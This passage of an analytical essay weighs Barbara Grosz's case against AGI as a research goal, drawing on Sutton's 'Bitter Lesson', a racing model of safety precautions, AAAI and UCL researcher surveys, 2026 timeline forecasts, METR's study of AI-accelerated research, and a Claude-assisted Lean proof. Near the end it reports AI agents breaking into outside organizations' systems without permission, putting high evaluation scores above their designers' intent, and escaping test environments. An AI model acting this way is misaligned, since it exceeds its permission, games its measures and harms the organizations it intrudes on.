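Russell himself doesn't think the potential value of AGI justifies building it by present methods. Most of the same essay is about what goes wrong when a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified badly. A more capable machine will pursue that objective more effectively, which makes the mistake worse. He recommends machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. He thinks AGI would be enormously valuable if researchers first changed how they build AI, and quoting the quadrillions without that condition omits the essay's main argument.

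### Do general methods win?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. He wrote that seventy years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought the same thing had happened repeatedly:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
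2. This helps at first, and it is satisfying.
3. Meanwhile, computing keeps getting cheaper.
4. Programs that rely on large amounts of search or learning overtake the programs with built-in knowledge, which may be hard to adapt to the extra computing power.

Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search, and this disappointed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton also recalls a speech recognition competition that the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored in the 1970s, in which entrants that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to more statistical methods. Grosz's early work on speech systems was part of the same research program.

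Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a reply, "A Better Lesson", that people still supply much of the ingenuity. For example, the networks that recognize images work partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

Sutton's lesson also concerns general methods, which can produce narrow systems. Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of molecules. A researcher could accept "The Bitter Lesson" and still use learning and search only to build narrow systems for hospitals. An argument from Sutton's lesson to AGI needs the further claim that a single system trained on many subjects will do better at each of them than a system trained on one.

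Language is a good test of that claim because it is Grosz's own field. She told Ford in 2018 that dialogue systems essentially didn't work and that deep learning had not been shown to help with common-sense reasoning. That was a fair description of the systems of the time.

One standard test of common sense then was the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A program has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Grammar doesn't help, so the program has to know something about trophies and suitcases. HellaSwag, a test from 2019, describes an everyday scene and asks which of four endings is most likely. Its makers chose incorrect endings that fooled the language models of the time but almost never fooled people.

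A newer test, τ²-bench, is closer to Grosz's work on collaboration. In one part, a model acts as a support agent for a phone company and has to get a customer's phone working. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can change the settings on the phone, so they have to solve the problem together.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 58% (2016) | over 90% (2019) |
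| HellaSwag | below 48% (2019) | 95% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| τ²-bench, phone support | 49% (mid-2025) | 97% (GPT-5, August 2025) |

People get about 95% on HellaSwag, so GPT-4 roughly matched them. OpenAI measured the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results itself. In τ²-bench, another language model plays the customer, and its replies are probably more patient and literal than those of a person whose phone has stopped working.

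It is debatable whether these systems have common sense. In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including some of the challenge's designers, concluded that programs had beaten it without acquiring common sense. The sentences turned out to be a poorer test than they had hoped. Deep learning may not produce full common sense, but it is no longer plausible that it doesn't help with common-sense reasoning.

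General models have also beaten specialized ones at language tasks. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on a set of questions like those in US medical licensing exams. Later in 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4, which had no special medical training, by improving their prompts. The Oxford trial with members of the public showed that such a score doesn't mean people will get good medical advice. But the result does suggest that broad training can prepare a model for medical questions better than one might expect.

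This is the best evidence for pursuing generality. McCarthy's barometer example helps to explain it: one way to find a building's height with a barometer is to offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. People doing almost any task that involves language may need to know about janitors, and a system that has learned only from medical papers won't know about them.

But the history of these models doesn't show that AGI was the right goal for the researchers who made them possible. The transformer, the design behind the models, came from work on translation. So did attention, which lets a network draw on the relevant words of a sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014, and the Google researchers who built the transformer reported record scores for translating English into German and French. Like the AlphaFold team, both groups had a specific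 task, an accepted measure and good data.

OpenAI, which did have AGI as its goal, then trained a transformer on thousands of books without a particular task in mind. In June 2018, the year of Grosz's interview, it reported that this model beat the previous best score for choosing the right ending to a short story by 8.9 percentage points, an early sign that deep learning could help with common sense. Google, which wanted to improve its search results, released a similar general model that October. So researchers working on a narrow task invented the transformer, and both an AGI company and a search company discovered how general it was. OpenAI's ambition probably explains why it spent so much on making the models bigger before anyone knew what they would be good for.

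Sutton's lesson counts against Grosz's theory of collaboration, a careful account of what people know and intend, which is the sort of thing he says researchers should stop building in. (The theory might still be useful for checking whether a system collaborates well, however the system learned to do it.) The lesson counts equally against the methods of McCarthy and Voss, who also wanted AGI. McCarthy wanted to reach it with logic, and Voss and Jovanović with an architecture modeled on human thought. Voss and Jovanović consider statistical methods very unlikely to succeed. Sutton doesn't think large language models are the answer either. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Even if the whole field agreed to pursue AGI, researchers could therefore still disagree almost as much about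 what to do next.

### Someone will build it anyway

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Anthropic believes powerful AI could be very dangerous, but gives a similar reason for building it. It says that if such AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be among those in the lead.

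The argument requires three premises: someone will build AGI whatever careful people do, how well it goes depends a lot on who builds it, and careful people have much more influence as builders than they would as critics or regulators. None of these premises requires AGI to be desirable, so someone could accept the argument while wishing nobody had ever thought of AGI.

One reply is that every careful group that joins gives the others another competitor. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins.

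Suppose one team has an ability of 0.6 and another 0.5, and each team's score is its ability minus its level of precautions. If both take full precautions, they score −0.4 and −0.5, and the stronger team wins with no risk of disaster. But the weaker team can win by reducing its precautions from 1 to 0.85, which raises its score to −0.35 and creates a 15% risk of disaster. The stronger team then has a reason to cut its own precautions. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger.

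A team that didn't mind losing would have no reason to cut its precautions, so the model gives some support to OpenAI's charter promise to assist a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. It also suggests asking whether a new careful company replaces a reckless one or adds another entrant. So far, new companies seem to have added entrants. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, which is still in the race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

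The first premise, that AGI is inevitable, is also partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe it are more likely to work on AGI. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022) that people have held back from other attractive technologies, such as human cloning. Defenders can answer that cloning a person doesn't make anyone much money. That difference does make restraint harder with AGI, but it doesn't show that restraint is impossible.

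Even a careful founder may not keep much control. Hassabis told Ford that when Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to an ethics board and to let DeepMind set its own research plans. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years trying and failing to get more independence from Google. In his Guardian interview, Hassabis said that if it had been up to him, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold. He was one of the first to found a company to build AGI, and he still couldn't choose the pace. This considerably weakens the argument, because the reason for taking part was to have influence.

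### Marcus, LeCun and what "general" should mean

Some researchers think AGI is achievable but would spend the money on something else for now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that deep learning needs to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, which are better for reasoning. He doesn't consider AGI impossible. The $100,000 bet he offered Musk in 2022 was only that it wouldn't exist by the end of 2029, and he later co-authored the ten-ability definition. In 2017 he proposed an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. It would work on problems too big for a university and too long-term for a company, which is close to what McCarthy wanted.

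In October 2025, Marcus wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was investing in the wrong AI and should build specialized tools for particular problems instead of one-size-fits-all chatbots. He agrees with Grosz about what to build now, but mainly because he thinks current methods are unreliable. His position is consistent, since a general system could be a good aim for basic research while narrow systems are better products. But it is open to Sutton's objection. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and general models improved greatly on many tests over the next few years. He can reply that they improved partly by using symbolic tools such as code interpreters.

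In "AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that human intelligence isn't general at all, and only seems so to us because we don't notice the tasks we can't do. They think AI should therefore specialize. In place of AGI, they propose a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do.

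LeCun and Hassabis had already argued about this in public in December 2025. LeCun pointed out that the optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber is either on or off, a visual task is a rule that gives a yes or no for every pattern of a million signals. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 such rules, and the brain's connections can store only a minute fraction of them. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of world it learns from, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

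He seems to be right, because a system that can learn to do anything important is hard to tell apart from what Goertzel and Wang meant by AGI, or from the system Nilsson wanted in 2005. The 2026 paper's objection applies better to a single model that is supposed to know everything from the start.

Researchers still face a practical choice between one system that can do many jobs and many systems that each learn one. Specialized systems can be smaller, cheaper and easier to test, which would help reduce the "generality debt" that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. But they used to be hard to change. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2012 that moving IBM's Watson from quiz questions to insurance would take so much reprogramming that it would be like performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. If a system can learn a new job by itself, most of that work disappears. A hospital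 could then have its specialized system, but somebody would first have to build the general learner it came from.

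## How do AI researchers divide on the question?

Most people who argue about AGI in public are famous, run companies or have written papers on the subject, so their views may not be typical. Ford's interviews give some idea of what other leading researchers thought in 2018, when Grosz spoke to him. Two surveys published in March 2025 covered hundreds or thousands of less prominent researchers, but only one included a question close to whether AGI should come first.

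### The other people in Ford's book

Several of the 23 people Ford interviewed shared Grosz's doubts about how near AGI was. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon, because nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that most people know at once whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, while machines struggle with such questions. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep learning group, has compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

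This is close to Grosz's remark that the frightening scenarios were very far in the future, but it isn't an objection to the goal. Someone who thinks AI can't yet match an insect may want to build an artificial insect and work up from there, which is roughly what Brooks spent years trying to do. Etzioni's institute was working on common sense, which his elephant question tests and which McCarthy thought human-level AI needed most.

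Others in the book besides Hassabis wanted something like AGI. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum hoped to build a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child. David Ferrucci, who led the team behind Watson, had founded a company to build machines that understand what they read and can think problems through with people. His view is hard to account for if general intelligence and partnership are rival goals, because he wanted machines to understand so that they could work with people.

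Daphne Koller was perhaps closest to Grosz in practice, since she had just founded a company that uses machine learning to find drugs. She told Ford that stifling technology was the wrong way to deal with its risks, and Grosz would have agreed. Many of the others shared Grosz's view in 2018 that AGI was distant and that it was too early to fear it, but few called it the wrong direction as bluntly as she did.

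Ford's interviewees are not a representative sample of AI researchers. He chose people who were already well known, and they include a philosopher and the founder of a company that makes brain implants.

### What AAAI asked

AAAI, the society Grosz once led, invited its whole community to answer a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. The 475 respondents are probably more like Grosz's colleagues than like OpenAI's staff. According to AAAI, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

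*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the result that bears most directly on AGI as a goal: 77% of respondents prioritize systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile over the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23% have the opposite priority. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds two less often quoted results, on pausing research and on public control.

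| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI | 77% |
| Put the direct pursuit of AGI first | 23% |
| Think scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI | 76% |
| Oppose pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place | 70% |
| Want public control of any AGI that private companies develop | 82% |

Eryk Salvaggio, one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, uses the 77% to support his argument that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), he writes that most of the experts AAAI polled "would appear to agree".

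They may agree, but the question doesn't show it, because the two options don't exclude each other. Nearly all airline pilots would put a safe flight ahead of reaching their destination, but that wouldn't mean they thought they were flying to the wrong place. A researcher who is trying to build AGI and wants it to be safe can honestly choose the first option, and so can one who thinks the whole idea of AGI is a mistake.

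The other answers suggest that many of the 77% were not against AGI research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of respondents put risk and benefit first and also opposed a pause (77 plus 70, minus 100). They seem to have wanted researchers to continue carefully.

The 23% figure for AGI is in some ways the more surprising one, since almost nobody favors systems with an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Perhaps these respondents took the question to be about applied and basic research, in which case they were giving McCarthy's answer.

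A more useful question would make respondents weigh research goals against each other. For example, a survey could ask how they would divide a hundred new research jobs among AGI, systems that complement people, and everything else. Someone who gave AGI ten of the jobs would reject it as a north-star goal but accept it as one goal among many. AAAI's question can't distinguish that person from someone who would give it none.

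### How many people the 77% represents

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so the percentages describe only those who chose AGI, though news reports usually apply them to all 475 respondents. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI. If the share who chose AGI was between those two figures, about 150 to 260 people answered, and the 77% represents about 115 to 200 of them.

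The 150 answers are still enough to establish a majority among those who answered. The usual margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, but it doesn't account for the larger uncertainty about who chose to answer. People with strong opinions about AGI, for or against, were presumably more likely to pick the topic.

Salvaggio mentions a much earlier kind of selection. Students rarely train for a career they think impossible or undesirable, so the people who work on AGI are mostly those who already believed in it. A survey of AGI companies would therefore probably find a lot of support for AGI, but this would be little evidence of whether the goal is a good one. The same reasoning applies to a survey of university ethicists.

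### When researchers could choose both

AAAI asked respondents to rate the value of focusing AI reasoning research on human-level reasoning and, separately, on reasoning in particular domains, so they could support both the general aim and the narrow one.

| Focus of reasoning research | Valuable | Essential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level reasoning | 41.6% | 47.0% | 88.6% |
| Domain-specific reasoning | 49.6% | 42.8% | 92.4% |

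Support for "human-level" and "domain-specific" is nearly equal, and more people called human-level reasoning essential. Human-level reasoning is only part of AGI, and a different subset of respondents answered these questions. Still, the answers make it hard to believe that three-quarters of the community have no interest in matching human abilities. The near-even split also suggests that much of the 77% comes from respondents having to choose.

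The term "AGI" may also have affected the answers. Stuart Russell, who was on AAAI's panel, calls it "a little bit of a marketing term" in McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*. He says it distinguishes a group of people who think of themselves as working on the long-term goal. If he is right, people answering a question about "the direct pursuit of AGI" are partly saying whether they belong to that group, and someone who has worked on human-level reasoning for thirty years may not want to be counted in it.

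### Doubts about the method

The 76% who doubted that scaling would yield AGI were judging a method, not the goal. The technology site eWeek nevertheless ran *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) with a headline that 76% of researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". McCarthy wanted human-level AI more than almost anyone, and he too would have doubted that scaling would yield it.

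Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, also doubts that bigger models will be enough, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. AAAI asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to use explicit symbols and rules, as Marcus recommends. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half would.

This does matter for the resource claim, because if most researchers think that scaling won't lead to AGI, they have reason to think the money companies spend on it is badly spent, even by the standards of people who want AGI. But these researchers might want to move the money to a different kind of AGI research, which would leave no more of it for other uses, such as hospitals.

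Respondents also worried about how hype affects research. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 79% thought public perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality, and 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research. Of those, 74% agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would call this a goal lottery. This supports their argument better than the 77% does, because these respondents were describing how their own field chooses its topics. However, hype about chatbots need not involve AGI.

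### The panel members

According to the panel's summary of the answers about AGI, quoted by Gizmodo, researchers favor collaborative and responsible development "rather than a race toward AGI". One can oppose a race without opposing the goal of building AGI, as OpenAI does in its charter.

The panel's 24 members included both Brooks and Etzioni from Ford's book, but its report is not uniformly skeptical. Its chapter on embodied AI, which Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia chaired, finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that match or exceed human performance in the physical world, but says that nobody can yet build one that does so across a broad range of tasks.

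In the chapter on ethics and safety, about 58% of respondents were concerned that AI ethics research lacks resources. This fits Grosz's complaint, but it doesn't show that AGI research took those resources. About 56% thought that people working on short-term ethical concerns and those working on long-term questions should coordinate better. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh hold the same position, which seems to be more popular among researchers than the public quarrels of 2023 would suggest.

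AAAI's video discussion of AGI appeared online in December 2025, with Russell, Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as panelists and Rossi as moderator. The same four had been due to hold an AAAI webinar in June, which UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) advertised as a balanced look at AGI's "tremendous potential" and the "serious considerations" around developing it. That framing is closer to the survey's first option than to Grosz's question, because it concerns how to weigh AGI's risks against its benefits and leaves open whether the field should aim for something else.

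### The London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and 4,260 responses were usable. Over three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether AGI is inevitable, but not whether it is a good aim. The question did not define AGI, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), describes a sense of technological inevitability in AI research.

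About four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favor, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to be in favor. This gives some support to the worry that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling, although people who are enthusiastic about AI may simply be more inclined to hold both opinions.

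O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. They see this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in policy and the media. The 3% excludes alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%), which they counted separately. Including these would raise the figure to at most about 10%, so most researchers' main worry was still something else.

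The answers also allow a rough test of whether the attention claim holds for researchers, whom Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't cover. Each respondent had to name one main worry, so a researcher preoccupied with AGI had little room to mention anything else. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. But they also named privacy more often (5% compared with 2%). They named hype less often (2% compared with 10%).

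Researchers who believed AGI will come tended to be more concerned about one present harm and less concerned about exaggeration, presumably because they don't think the claims are exaggerated. This is only a correlation, and believing that AGI will come isn't the same as working on it, but it is some evidence against the idea that researchers who take AGI seriously overlook the harm AI does now.

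The answers about control support critics of AGI more. Most respondents thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Asked by O'Donovan and colleagues how governments should change their funding, researchers clearly favored health care and education and were much less keen on military AI. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% to 4%), and only 18% of respondents were women. This fits Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument that a field's goals depend on who chooses them. But respondents did not share Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' remedy. *Visions, values, voices* reports that they wanted to involve the public downstream and not upstream, where the goals are chosen.

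Henry Kautz, who wrote the AAAI report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions of AI lag a year or two behind the technology. Tech Brew points out that UCL's respondents answered in June and July 2024, before reasoning models were released. If Kautz is right about the lag, many of them were judging AGI by what AI could do in 2022 or 2023.

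## Does the argument hold if AGI is no longer far off?

Grosz's case against AGI rests partly on her 2018 forecast that the consequences people fear from it are "very far in the future". If Kautz is right that researchers' impressions of AI lag a year or two behind the technology, a forecast that old needs checking.

It was an ordinary forecast at the time. In *When Will Science Achieve AI*, Ford reports that the people he interviewed guessed, on average, that AGI would arrive in 2099. Only two let him publish their names with their guesses, Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Rodney Brooks (2200). If Grosz guessed at all, she did so anonymously. Some of the others thought AGI might come within 20 years, so even then there was no consensus that it was far off.

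Most of Ford's interviewees either dismissed the existential danger from superintelligence or thought AGI was too distant for anyone to make progress on the problem. Like Grosz, nearly all of them stressed dangers that would arise long before AGI, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks on critical AI-controlled systems, biased software, and threats to privacy and democracy.

### Forecasts in 2026

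Recent forecasts mostly give much earlier dates. They still disagree by decades, partly because they are about different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one of the later dates, from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047.

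It is easy to forget the "if". Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's even-odds date is really in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since it combines median answers to separate questions.)

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the community's predicted date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 as of July 2026. That system has to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions, which the expert panel's AGI wouldn't have to do. But it doesn't have to beat professionals at every office job.

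Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He has also said that present systems lack some abilities, such as continuing to learn from experience. His forecasts are harder to use as evidence because he has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

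The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. The group has moved its dates several times this year:

- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
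- Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote in August that their dates had become only slightly earlier.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

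| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's interviewees, 2018 | AGI, which each could interpret differently | 2099 (average) |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at all office work | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a long Turing test and builds a model car, among other tasks | October 2032 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
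| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Even some skeptics now give dates for AGI that people in 2018 would have considered early. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and people took this as a rebuke to the industry.

### The evidence behind the November forecast

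The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of work by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on an index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

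Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. And outsiders can't check most of the work, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution if METR is right, but it means everyone else has to trust the conclusion.

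Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, it would be odd for the models to be improving only twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or progress may depend mostly on steps that faster workers can't speed up, such as running large experiments. Either explanation is a reason not to extrapolate from employees' estimates of their own productivity.

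OpenAI's own analysis, published later in November, found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The critics quoted in the article also doubt that the money and computing power behind recent progress will keep growing.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They responded mostly by doubting the model rather than the measurement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%. He worries that some people are treating this possibility as the expected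 outcome.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge had worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

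The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within about a day, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
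3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and not an easier one with the same name.
4. Several separate checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof of their own reliability.

That makes the result much easier to trust than most claims about AI, since nobody has to rely on a company's word. Claude's share of the credit is less certain, because the only account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Human mathematicians also still have to understand the argument, which Alpöge says he published before mastering the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

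Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. Its forecast, made three months ahead, was too pessimistic, even though the company had good reason to be optimistic about its model.

The proof is still poor evidence that AGI has arrived. Mathematics is unusually good for training and testing AI because a computer can check the answers. There is no equivalent check for advice to a patient, or for a decision about which of two children's treatments should change. Claude also writes code and holds conversations, so it is far more general than the specialized systems Grosz had in mind in 2018. But its makers and METR agree that it can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models.

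### How far to trust the forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who took company leaders' six-month predictions and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

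The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same tendency. In April and May, its members predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert takes to do it. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but a good record over 18 months is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050. Company leaders nearly always predict fast progress, so they do well by this measure whenever progress happens to be fast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds that every group has moved its dates closer in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

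Grosz's premise that AGI is "very far in the future" can't be justified with that much uncertainty. It requires confidence that AGI isn't near, and hardly anyone has good grounds for that confidence. Even the panel's figures imply about a one in five chance of AGI within 13 years.

### People without jobs

Grosz named two consequences of AGI that she thought were distant, the first being "people not having jobs". The best-known evidence on this comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use the records of a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. They compared workers within the same firms so that one company's bad year wouldn't look like an effect of AI. Employment of older workers in the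 same occupations had not fallen.

In an August 2026 update, the gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19%, but the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Most people still have their jobs, and the trouble is mostly among those trying to get their first one.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The two findings may be compatible. A company that needs fewer beginners can stop hiring them, and a study of people who already have jobs would mostly miss that. Denmark also has a different labor market, and the Danish data are older.

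However large the effect is, most people don't call the systems involved AGI. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer has a problem now, and someone who first learns of it from an article on AGI has not been distracted from present problems.

The 2025 Stanford paper also partly supports her view of what to build. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and held up where they mostly use it to augment their own work. But some jobs may just be easier to automate, in which case designing AI differently wouldn't save them.

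### Robots run amok

The other distant consequence was "robots run amok". No robots have done so, but in 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into the computer systems of outside organizations without permission. Mother Jones says the most prominent case showed the models' tendency to prioritize high evaluation scores over what their designers wanted.

The software in these incidents was "out of control" in the ordinary sense, because it did something harmful that its makers had not intended and did not immediately notice. The incidents are still far from an AI takeover.

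Grosz would have easily fit them into her account. She told Ford that Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users quickly taught to post offensive messages, was an example of designers not thinking enough about how they released a system into the "wild". When asked about the dangers of AI, she said, "Will there be a disaster? That depends on what choices we make", and mentioned how developers test, verify and set up their systems. An agent that gets out of its test environment is a failure of that work.

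The incidents therefore support Grosz's advice to study the systems we have, but they count against her reason for setting runaway AI aside. In 2018, a researcher who wanted to study how AI escapes human control had almost nothing to observe, whereas now there are logs to study. If Grosz's best defense was that thinking about AGI was guesswork while work on present systems gets results, that defense now supports a good deal of research that she would have called futuristic.

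### What is left of Grosz's argument

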